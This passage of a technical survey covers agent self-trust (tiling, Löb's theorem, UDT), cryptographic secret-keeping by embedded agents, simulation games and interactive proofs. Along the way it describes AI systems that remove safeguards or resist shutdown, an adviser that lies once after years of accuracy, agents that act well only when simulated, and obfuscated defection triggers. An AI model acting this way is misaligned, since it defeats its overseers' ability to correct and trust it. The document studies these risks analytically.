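Emmy can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any agent that relies on Peano arithmetic. Each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, although the purpose was to build more capable agents.

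*A simple model of the Löbstacle* applies Löb's theorem, which helped two FairBots to cooperate, to trust in a chain of agents that can each quit, continue the chain or explode. If a proof that continuing goes well would make it go well, then by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. But the argument works only if the agents consider their options in a favourable order. If an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct statement about continuing, its trust in itself fails. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes another toy problem, in which a program that accepts provably safe successors cannot prove itself safe until its designer adjusts its rule.

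*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* also argues that people have misread the theorem. Whether a logic is sound depends on how it relates to the world, so no agent can establish its own soundness by logic alone, and people reason well without doing so. This interpretation doesn't help Emmy as long as her rule demands a proof, but it suggests a different rule that would also let her rely on evidence about how well she reasons.

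An agent could instead keep part of itself fixed. Emmy might contain a small proof checker that never changes, and accept a change to the rest of her program only if it comes with a proof that the new program has some stated property. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar requirement for software that can inspect and modify itself. The checker doesn't have to approve its own replacement, so the obstacle doesn't arise. However, Emmy can then never improve the checker or its axioms, and somebody has to specify the property precisely.

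### Probabilistic agents and reflective oracles

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. The usual proof has a step that relies on anything that follows from two provable statements also being provable. If "provable" is replaced with "at least 90% likely", this step fails, because the chance that two 90% likely statements are both true can be as low as 80%. An agent can therefore believe that it is usually right without having to believe everything it might conclude.

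Armstrong removed an objection to self-trust, but he did not show when a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. To trust them, the agent needs beliefs about agents like itself, and probability theory had no good tools for such beliefs. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein supplied one, the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if the program can consult the oracle.

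Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. It avoids the contradiction by answering "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow either answer in a tie.

With such an oracle, Emmy can reason about another agent as powerful as she is and look up everything it will do. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work with him on tiling, Demski describes this as a sort of "prophecy" and points out that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can anticipate. Reflective oracles therefore leave out the problem in Vingean reflection, which is how to trust an agent whose actions you cannot foresee. Also, no known physical process could provide such an oracle.

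### Trust as not wanting to interfere

LessWrong, a forum where much of this research first appeared, explains that one logical agent trusts another if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead defines trust as one agent not preferring to modify another, given the opportunity. The paper specifies which modifications are possible, much as a cryptographer specifies what an attacker can do.

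A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in this sense, even when it could remove those properties from them. Demski and colleagues have four uses for this idea in mind. First, an AI system that trusts its later versions will leave its safeguards in place. Second, tiling can serve as a test of decision theories, because a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Third, it could help people know when they can trust an AI system. Fourth, an AI system that trusts people will not interfere when they want to modify it or shut it down.

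Many ways of making decisions fail to tile, as the counterfactual mugging problem shows. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks Emmy for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, however, paying only loses her $10, and she should refuse according to both causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories. If she follows either theory and hears about the game before the toss, she will want to change herself into an agent that pays.

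Schelling would have told Emmy to find a commitment device, such as a contract that fines her more than $10 for refusing. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is meant to make such devices unnecessary. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it pays. It doesn't need a device to control its later self, but it may still need one to convince others, since Bob, unlike Omega, can't predict what Emmy would do and would need evidence.

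UDT has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses an entire policy π, which assigns a response to every observation, so as to maximise

E[u | I follow π],

where u is the agent's utility. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time. On observing o, it chooses the action a that maximises

E[u | I respond to o with a].

Both averages use the beliefs that the agent had before it observed anything.

### Why a UDT agent would leave itself alone

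Demski and colleagues' proof that UDT 1.1 tiles pairs every act of self-modification with a harmless imitation. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the imitation is a convincing pretence of soldering. Any policy that includes rewiring therefore has a counterpart that looks the same from outside, in which the robot only pretends to rewire itself and then behaves as the rewiring would have made it behave.

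The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on this outward behaviour. The two policies therefore have the same value. So for every self-modifying policy, the agent has an equally good one that leaves its program unchanged, and it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem needs some such assumption, because the world might otherwise punish agents for staying the same. Demski and colleagues would call it unfair to punish an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python, but cryptography makes such unfairness easy to arrange. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against a copy with one extra space. Remote attestation also exposes an agent that only pretends to have rewritten itself, because the chip reports the old program. An agent that others will judge by the hash of its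 program may therefore have good reason to rewrite itself, and the theorem does not cover such an agent.

Even in a fair world, the result doesn't help much with Vingean reflection. A UDT 1.1 agent settles all its responses in advance in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Real agents have to leave some of their thinking for when a situation arises.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate its decisions. Suppose Emmy presses a red or a green button, forgets her choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If she thinks the other choice is red with probability p, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so she presses red whenever p is above 2/3. Such an agent would gain by rewiring itself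 to press green both times.

Demski and colleagues therefore add assumptions that rule out such traps. Suppose Emmy is playing chess, and today she could rewire herself to move her knight tomorrow. The rewiring fixes only that one response. Their argument that she has no reason to do it goes as follows:

1. By a version of the fairness assumption, rewiring herself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so today and moving the knight tomorrow.
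2. That is worth no more than the best ordinary action today, meaning one that doesn't modify her, followed by the knight move.
3. That in turn is worth no more than the best ordinary action today followed by the best move tomorrow.
4. She expects that whatever move comes out of a search for the best pair of choices will be worth at least as much as the best move.
5. The choices coordinate, so the move that is best as part of the pair is also the one that UDT 1.0 would choose tomorrow by itself.
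6. She already knows that she will use UDT 1.0 tomorrow, so she can expect all this value from the best ordinary action without rewiring anything.

The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in that Emmy has to know how she will choose her move, but not which move she will make.

The fourth step assumes that Emmy already expects her later reasoning to do at least as well as her best present guess. Suppose she estimates that the knight move gives her an 80% chance of winning, but worries that she will be tired tomorrow and that whatever she picks then will give her only a 70% chance on average. She should then fix the knight move today, and the theorem does not apply. The assumption is also much of what an agent wants to know before it trusts a successor. Demski and colleagues admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because Emmy must know how good her move will be before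 she knows what it is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note that has not been peer reviewed, tries to weaken this assumption. The proof uses the assumption only once, so a shortfall carries through without growing. If Emmy expects tomorrow's choice to fall short of the best by at most 10 percentage points, rewiring can seem better by at most 10 points. The note then argues that the average shortfall shrinks to zero for a suitable learning agent.

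An agent's average error can shrink to zero while it keeps making mistakes. An agent that erred only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 10 mistakes in the first 1,000 days and 20 in the first million. If one of those mistakes led it to rewrite itself permanently, a low average would not undo the damage. Demski and colleagues give another reason to expect that realistic theorems will have to limit self-modification. An agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

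### Damage, messages and ignorant predecessors

The theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known and certain. For an embedded agent, though, almost any action might affect its program. A robot that walks through rain could unintentionally damage its circuits. The 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, therefore assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

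In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he says the sequel began at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. The two-button example shows why messages could help. If Emmy can leave herself a note that she pressed green, she will press green again for $10 rather than red for nothing. She can foresee this, so she presses green the first time, without rewiring herself. If somebody else could have written the note, she needs to recognise it as her own, which a digital signature could help her do.

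UDT agents also have a problem with trust in the opposite direction, because they defer to a predecessor who knew less. Suppose Omega's coin has a bias that Emmy doesn't know, and she sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If Omega considers what she would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should pay as long as she thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them and pay.

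An agent with limited computing time may have a predecessor that knows almost nothing. A logical inductor's early prices, for example, can be nearly arbitrary because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to build this into UDT, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

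### When one logical inductor should trust another

A logical inductor's beliefs are prices. In a simple sense, it trusts its later self about a statement if, supposing tomorrow's price were 90 cents, it would set today's price at 90 cents too. If it gives a 60% chance to a price of 90 cents tomorrow and a 40% chance to 20 cents, today's price should be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 cents.

Sam Eisenstat found a way to impose this condition on a logical inductor's beliefs about all its later prices. They need special treatment because a statement listing every price on a later day is far longer than any the inductor would normally price. However, an inductor could satisfy the condition by being certain that its prices will never change. It would then trust its later self completely and expect to learn nothing, so trust must involve more than this condition.

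Demski now wants to ask the same question about two different inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He asks when one should come to trust the other. In 2026 he set aside the attempt to perfect updateless decision theory and turned to agents that simply update on what they learn. According to *Abram Demski*, his project page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he did so because this approach is somewhat closer to what happens at leading AI companies.

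The definition of a logical inductor implies some deference. Suppose the human inductor can see the AI inductor's prices in time, and those prices are systematically closer to the truth. A trader could then buy whatever the AI inductor prices higher than the human inductor does, and sell whatever it prices lower. Unless the human inductor adjusted its prices, the trader would make unlimited profits, which the definition rules out. The human inductor must therefore eventually take the AI inductor's prices into account.

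This argument works best for questions that someone eventually settles, such as whether a program halts or a conjecture has a proof. A trader cannot build the same record on whether people would approve of a plan after long reflection, because that question may never be settled. The argument also gives no date by which the human inductor will have learned whom to trust, and a person who has to decide this year whether to let an AI system run a laboratory needs such a date.

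A good record is also weaker evidence when it comes from an agent with aims. According to an earlier description of Demski's work at MATS, intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. An adviser who wants power might give accurate answers for years and then lie once, when the decision is important enough. A logical inductor has no aims, so it has no motive to do this.

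Demski's wider plans would bring aims into the theory. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions people who are unsure what they value, groups whose members want different things, and agents that do not share the same concepts. He can imagine solving the problems of logical uncertainty without learning much about when people should trust AI systems. He thinks those solutions would mainly help AI systems whose values somebody has already specified to trust their successors.

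### The approved program and the right approval

Suppose Emmy writes a successor and signs the hash of its program. The successor signs the hash of its own successor, and so on for 100 generations. Anyone can check the signatures back to Emmy and use remote attestation to confirm that the latest approved program is the one running. These checks show that each program had its predecessor's approval, but not that any approval was right. If the third successor approved a program that later acted against its makers, every signature would still be valid.

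A wrong approval is far more likely than a hash collision. For the 256-bit hash and the attacker considered earlier, the chance of finding two programs with the same hash is at most about 2^−96. Over 100 generations it is still less than 2^−89, though the real risk from stolen keys and faulty chips is far higher. If each approval has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, that rises to about 90%, and a longer hash would not improve either figure.

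A tiling theorem would replace separate judgements about 100 successors with one argument. If every agent with certain properties approves only successors that also have them, then checking the first agent is enough. But the errors would no longer be independent, so a flaw in the argument could undermine the case for trusting every successor.

Demski and colleagues leave the hardware out of their description of an agent's design, on the condition that it runs the software faithfully. Attestation and proofs of execution are meant to check that condition. Without such a check, a theorem about Emmy's design gives no assurance about what she will do, because somebody could have replaced her program with another. An agent that builds successors therefore needs both a reason to approve a program and a way to know that the approved program is the one that runs, and cryptography can provide only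 the second.

### Whether idealised results are useful

Critics object that no real agent resembles the ones in these theorems, and the researchers largely agree. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from giving significant practical advice. The proof of their main result requires an agent that reasons about its own expectations, and the known framework for doing this consistently is not computationally feasible. When Demski advertised for collaborators, he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on it. He thought this was partly because people expect powerful AI to arrive before the theory is ready.

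He replies that the theory can already rule out some designs. If an AI system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. A real system might keep a safeguard that an ideal agent would remove, because it hasn't noticed it could remove it, but this protection would weaken as the system became more capable. The positive theorems are less useful for now, since they assume the agent's later choices will be good enough.

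In a discussion of Demski's project, a reader asked whether it might be enough to keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let everything beneath it become very powerful. Demski doubted that this would be enough for algorithms that nobody fully understands, because learning might produce inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

Another reader suggested slightly damaging the code of a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, letting the program edit itself, and seeing whether it repairs the damage, then repeating the test with more damage. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a program to check every line of play, so at first it could verify its repairs without trusting anything. The experiment would begin to test Vingean reflection only if the game were too large for the damaged program to search.

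## Whether an agent that is part of its world can keep a secret

An agent that signs the hash of its successor needs a signing key that nobody else has. Cryptographers usually assume that an honest party can keep such a key. Blum's Alice talks to Bob by telephone, and he learns only what she tells him about herself. Emmy, the embedded agent, is a program on a machine in the same world as her opponents, one of whom may own the machine.

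Security proofs typically make four assumptions that may not hold for an embedded agent:

| Assumption | What can happen to an embedded agent | What an opponent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| An honest party's memory is private | Someone reads the agent's program and data | Every key and secret the agent holds |
| Its random choices are fresh and private | Someone predicts them or makes the agent repeat them | Whatever those choices were meant to hide |
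| It runs once, from start to finish | Someone restarts it or runs several copies | Answers that the agent would never have given together |
| Its opponents have limited computing power | It meets agents far more capable than itself | A way to solve the problem that protects the secret |

If an opponent can read everything in Emmy's memory, no protocol can help her, because he can run her program himself and do whatever she could have done. He doesn't have to understand her program, because anyone who has a neural network's parameters can run a copy of the network.

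The assumption about computing power is the easiest for an embedded agent to meet. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need nearly 800 times the age of the universe to try 2^128 keys, so a bigger computer would be little help to an attacker. But a more capable agent might find a better method than trying every key, and a long-lived agent must keep its secrets for longer. Mathematicians have since factored numbers as large as those in Blum's coin toss.

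### Two answers from one random number

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows what an agent can lose if someone restarts it. Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows a secret number x without revealing it. A toy version uses powers of 2 modulo 23. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, Alice and Bob can do all arithmetic on exponents modulo 11. Alice's secret is x = 7, and her public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Recovering x from the public key is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

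1. Alice picks a random r = 4 and sends t = 2^4 = 16.
2. Bob sends a random challenge, c = 2.
3. Alice answers s = r + cx = 4 + 14 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.
4. Bob checks that 2^s equals t × 13^c modulo 23. Both sides are 13, so he accepts.

Bob learns nothing about x from this run, because he could have produced the same record by himself. He could choose c = 2 and s = 7 first and then work out that t has to be 16. He can't use this trick to impersonate Alice, because he would have to send t before he knew c.

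Now suppose Bob can return Alice to the moment just after she chose r. This time he sends c = 5, and she answers 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. He subtracts one answer from the other and finds

x = (7 − 6)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3).

Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, so x = 7. Bob could instead run two copies of Alice with the same r and send each a different challenge. Neither copy would notice anything unusual. Alice can't protect herself by choosing a new r whenever she wakes up, because Bob can save her state after she chooses it.

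Cryptographers say that a party "knows" a secret if some efficient program, called an extractor, could obtain the secret by questioning and restarting that party. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001) explain in *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* that an attacker who can restart the prover only has to run the extractor. Such an attacker can therefore obtain the secret from any proof of knowledge, so this weakness doesn't mean that Schnorr's protocol is badly designed.

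Bellare and colleagues were thinking of smart cards. A thief who cannot read a card's memory may still be able to return the card to its initial state by disconnecting its battery, then query it again. Crashing a device can have the same effect if the device resumes from an earlier state. A program on a server is even easier to restart or copy, because whoever runs the server can save the program's memory and reload it.

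### Proofs that survive a restart

Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, asked whether a prover could reuse its random choices across many runs without revealing anything. In a resettable zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even after restarting the prover any number of times or questioning many copies in any order.

Their method makes the prover's random choices depend on the verifier's challenges. The verifier first commits to his challenges. The prover then feeds this commitment into a pseudorandom function and uses the output in place of fresh random numbers. The function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the toy example, Bob's commitment to the challenge 2 might give r = 4, and his commitment to 5 might give r = 9. Modulo 11, Alice's answers are then 4 + 2·7 = 7 and 9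 + 5·7 = 0. Bob has two equations but three unknowns (x and the two values of r), so he can't solve for x. If he repeats a commitment, Alice uses the same r again, but he can open the commitment only to the same challenge, so he gets the same answer.

Because Bob can still refuse to open his commitment, Canetti and colleagues could prove only that, in a simple protocol of this kind, he cannot tell which of several valid secrets the prover is using. This property is weaker than zero knowledge. Their full zero-knowledge proofs need more rounds as the security requirements grow, but a fixed number is enough if verifiers have registered public keys beforehand and the discrete logarithm problem is even harder than cryptographers usually assume.

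A restartable prover can prove that a statement is true, but not that it knows a secret. Proving only that a Schnorr public key has a matching x would be useless, since every public key has one. Bellare and colleagues therefore look for other ways to identify an agent. In the simplest, Bob sends a random message and Alice signs it with a scheme that makes no random choices. Restarting her gives Bob nothing he couldn't get by asking her to sign more messages, which a good signature scheme already withstands. They also use commitments and pseudorandom functions to repair several popular identification schemes, including one related to Schnorr's.

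Embedded agents also need protection when they act as verifiers. If Alice can restart Bob, she can learn that his next challenge will be 2, restart him, choose s = 7 and compute the matching t. Bob will then accept her even if she doesn't know x. In *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues study protocols that remain secure when an attacker can reset either party.

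These repairs protect a prover that others can restart or copy, but not one they can read. Canetti and colleagues still assume that the prover has a secret random string chosen once, that the verifier has limited computing power, and that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Under these assumptions, an embedded agent that others can copy but not read can prove things without revealing its secrets. If others can read the agent, they learn the key of its pseudorandom function, and its proofs no longer protect its secrets.

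### Hiding a secret in a public program

Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code have to make that code public. Such a program could still keep a secret if its code were scrambled so that reading it revealed no more than running it.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) defines an obfuscator as a program that rewrites other programs. The rewritten program must compute the same function as the original and be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything one can efficiently work out from its text, one could also work out by running the original on chosen inputs. The paper proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

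Two small programs show that a program's text can reveal more than any number of test runs. The first contains two random 256-bit strings, a and b. It outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second contains the same two strings and takes the text of another program as its input. It runs that program on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run the two programs would have to guess one of the strings to get anything but zeros. But someone who has the text of the first program, however scrambled, can give it to the second and get a 1, which shows that the first program doesn't always output 0.

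Barak and colleagues construct programs whose entire original source code can be quickly reconstructed from any efficient program that computes the same function. Even an obfuscator with unlimited time cannot prevent this. Yet someone who can only run the program cannot recover even one particular bit of the code noticeably better than by guessing. The researchers also construct signature schemes that meet the standard definition of security, but anyone can compute the secret key from any program that signs with it.

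These examples are contrived, and some useful programs can hide a secret even when anyone can read their code. A program that checks a password can store a hash of the password instead, so readers won't find the password if it is long and random. Barak and colleagues therefore suggested weaker definitions of obfuscation. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai later showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but their method isn't practical.

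Even a scheme that meets only the weaker definition can hide whether a program has a secret at all. Suppose a program opens a door only if someone enters a seed from which a pseudorandom generator produces a certain 1,000-bit string.

1. If the programmer replaced that string with a truly random one, nobody could efficiently notice, because the generator's output looks random.
2. Almost no random string is an output of the generator, so the altered program would almost certainly never open the door.
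3. It would then compute the same function as a program that always refuses, so nobody could tell the scrambled versions of those two apart.

So nobody without the seed can tell the scrambled original from a program that always refuses. Scrambling could protect Emmy's secrets, but it could also protect a program that cooperates with everyone except an opponent who sends a secret word.

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop people from using a program they cannot read. Someone who copies Emmy's signing program can sign messages in her name without learning her key. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, avoids this problem. It lets a machine run a program on encrypted data without being able to read the data. But the result is encrypted too, so someone has to keep the key that decrypts it.

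### Programs that run only once

Restarts would be harmless if a program worked only once. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which a user can run on only one input of their choice. Software alone cannot enforce this limit, because the user can copy the program before running it and then run the copy on another input.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's solution needs only a very simple device that holds two strings, outputs whichever one the user chooses, and destroys the other. If Bob's challenge had to be 2 or 5, Alice could give him a device holding her two answers, 7 and 6. He could get either answer but not both, so he couldn't work out x. For a program with a longer input, each bit of the input has its own device holding two keys. The keys the user chooses let them run an encrypted version of the program on that input only.

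Schlegel and Sun see one-time programs as a way for an agent to forget credibly. They note that these programs need secure hardware in practice, but suggest that quantum mechanics could in theory provide them. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, but Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila showed in 2013 that this isn't enough to make a program one-time if its input fully determines its output. Reading an answer that was certain in advance barely disturbs the quantum state, so the user can run the program backwards and then run it again.

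### When others can run the agent first

An opponent who can copy an agent can also simulate it to predict what it will do. Work on program equilibrium usually assumes that both players can do this with no deduction from their payoffs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and an amount is deducted from that player's payoff for doing so.

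In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and a company offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it steals, she loses $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, she expects theft and walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always did this, the company would always send an honest assistant, and she would be tempted to save the fee. There is an equilibrium in which she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, and the company steals 7% of the time. The company gains nothing by stealing more often, since

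1/6 × 150,000 = 25,000,

which is what it gets from honesty. Alice gains $16,250 on average. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would simulate just as often, but the company would steal only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation can help both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the simulated player never benefits. Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, as in this game, where Alice is the one who can simulate:

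| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by playing left whatever Alice does, so she plays down and gets 2. But if he expects her to simulate him, he will play right. She will see this and play up, giving her 1 and him 2. Being predictable works for Bob like a commitment, so being able to simulate him can leave Alice worse off, even if simulation takes no resources and is optional.

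Simulation can leave both players worse off if the simulated player needs to keep a secret. Suppose Alice invites Bob to join a business that would earn each of them 100, and Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she wouldn't try to rob him. But if she could easily simulate him choosing the password, she would steal his money. Bob would expect this and turn down the business, so neither of them would earn the 100.

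### What private randomness changes

These results assume that a simulation predicts even an agent's random choices. An agent with its own physical source of randomness would be harder to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns the probability of each action but not which action the agent will take. Bob's random password is then safe, and the business can go ahead.

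The same privacy can destroy cooperation in a trust game. Suppose Bob sends a robot to borrow money from Alice. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 20. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob would rather send that than one that always cooperates. He gains by lowering the rate further, until Alice barely gains by trusting the robot, which happens at 5/6, or about 83%. But then Alice gains too little from simulating the robot to justify doing it, so she stops. Bob then has no reason to send a trustworthy robot, and Alice refuses to lend.

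Cooperation can return if Alice has a safer option. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. Each player then gains 10 if it cooperates, while she loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. The robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. If Bob lowers its cooperation rate below 15/17, or about 88%, an Alice who has simulated it will switch to partial trust, which is worth less to him. At 88%, full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, so simulating can be worthwhile even if it takes 2 off her payoff. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot about 92% of the time and one that always defects about 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. On average, she gains about 3.4 and he gains about 17.2.

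If the robot could see how far Alice trusted it before it acted, simulation would not benefit both of them. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move first. They also construct games in which simulation can benefit both players only if the simulated player's randomness stays private.

Emmy therefore faces a choice that Blum's Alice doesn't. Private randomness protects her keys and passwords, but it also lets her defect at times no one can predict. If she wants others to trust her based on a simulation, she may do better to make the random choices that affect her conduct predictable and keep private only those that protect her keys.

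Both models also assume that the simulated agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or cannot act on that knowledge. An agent that could do both might cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), agents' uncertainty about whether they are being simulated can help them reach mutual cooperation.

### What secure hardware restores, and whom it requires one to trust

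One reply to all these difficulties is to run Emmy on secure hardware. This gives her much of the boundary that separates Alice from Bob, but keeping her memory private doesn't prevent restarts, as the smart cards show. Canetti and colleagues note that to withstand restarts, a card would need its own power supply or a rewritable memory that resists tampering and keeps its contents without power.

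A larger chip has the same problem if it stores Emmy's encrypted state on the owner's disk. The owner can't read the state, but he can replace it with an older one. The usual defence is a counter that only goes up. The chip advances the counter before Emmy answers a challenge, records the new value in her saved state, and won't load any state with a lower value. The counter has to be kept where the owner can't turn it back, either inside the chip or on machines that other people run.

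Emmy also has to trust the chip's source of randomness. A dishonest manufacturer could build in a pseudorandom generator and keep a copy of the seed. Emmy couldn't tell the numbers from truly random ones, but the manufacturer could predict all of them. A single Schnorr-style answer would then reveal x, because the manufacturer would know r. Emmy can reduce this risk by combining random bits from several sources with exclusive-or. The result is random as long as at least one source is trustworthy and the others can't depend on it.

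She can divide her secret in a similar way. Suppose one machine holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to x = 7. The machines choose the random numbers 1 and 3. For the challenge 2, the first answers 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and the second answers 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The answers add up to 7, as before. If an attacker restarts only the first machine and sends it the challenge 5, it answers 1 + 5 × 3 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. He can work out from the answers 7 and 5 that this machine's share is 3, but he still doesn't know x.

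Emmy then no longer depends on any single manufacturer or owner, as long as no attacker can read or restart both machines. This condition is plausible if the machines have different makers and belong to people who don't cooperate. If one person owns both, Emmy must rely on the hardware to protect the divided secret from that person. Two chips with the same flaw may also fail together.

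## What a successful check establishes about an agent

Suppose a family hires a travel agency, and the agency's program books the hotels and sends a passport to the consulate for a visa. Secure hardware can show the family which program is running, but the family has more at stake than that. It might want to know that:

1. the program the agency described is the one that ran;
2. the program's answers are correct;
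3. each of its actions obeys the agreed rules;
4. those rules protect the family's money and passport in the real world;
5. the program aims to arrange a good trip, and not, say, to earn commissions.

Remote attestation and proofs of execution deal with the first item. They can also tie an output to the program that produced it, but a program can run exactly as published and still give a wrong answer. If a neural network gives the wrong opening date for a hotel, the proof that this network produced the date is still valid, so the family needs some other way to check the date.

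### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a strong prover whom he doesn't trust, with only a small chance of accepting a false claim. A good example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990. Alice claims to have added up the values of a formula over every combination of its inputs, where each input is 0 or 1. Take the formula

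g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy.

The formula's four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. Bob could add these up himself, but a formula with 30 inputs has more than a billion values to add. He can check Alice's total without doing that addition. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101.

1. Alice leaves x open and adds up over y only, which gives p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 2. She sends this to Bob, who checks that p(0) + p(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
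2. Bob picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and asks Alice to justify p(10) = 52.
3. Alice sends q(y) = g(10, y) = 32y + 10. Bob checks that q(0) + q(1) = 10 + 42 = 52.
4. Bob picks another random number, say 4, and finds that q(4) = 138, which is 37 modulo 101. He works out g(10, 4) for himself, gets 37 as well, and accepts.

Now suppose Alice claims that the total is 10. The true p adds up to 9, so she has to send a different straight line, such as 6x + 2. Two different lines cross at most once, so her line almost certainly has the wrong value at Bob's random number. She then has to defend that wrong value in the next step, where she faces the same problem. Her chance of fooling Bob is at most 2/101. With 30 inputs, a formula of the same kind and a prime near 2^61, her chance is less than one in 10^16, and Bob still evaluates g only once.

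The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover's abilities or motives. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, provided the prover has unlimited computing power. Later "doubly efficient" protocols cover fewer computations but need only a polynomial amount of work from the prover.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) proposed training models to play Alice's part. Such a "self-proving" model gives an answer and then convinces a verifier that the answer is correct (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). The model only has to succeed on typical inputs, but whatever it does, the verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability, and the user then finds out. A test score offers much less, because the user of a model that gets 99% of test questions right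 can't tell whether today's question is one of the other 1%. The approach covers only questions that already have an interactive proof.

### Comparing two models with one experiment

Bob may instead want to know which of two models is more accurate. Suppose both predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) lets him question two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest.

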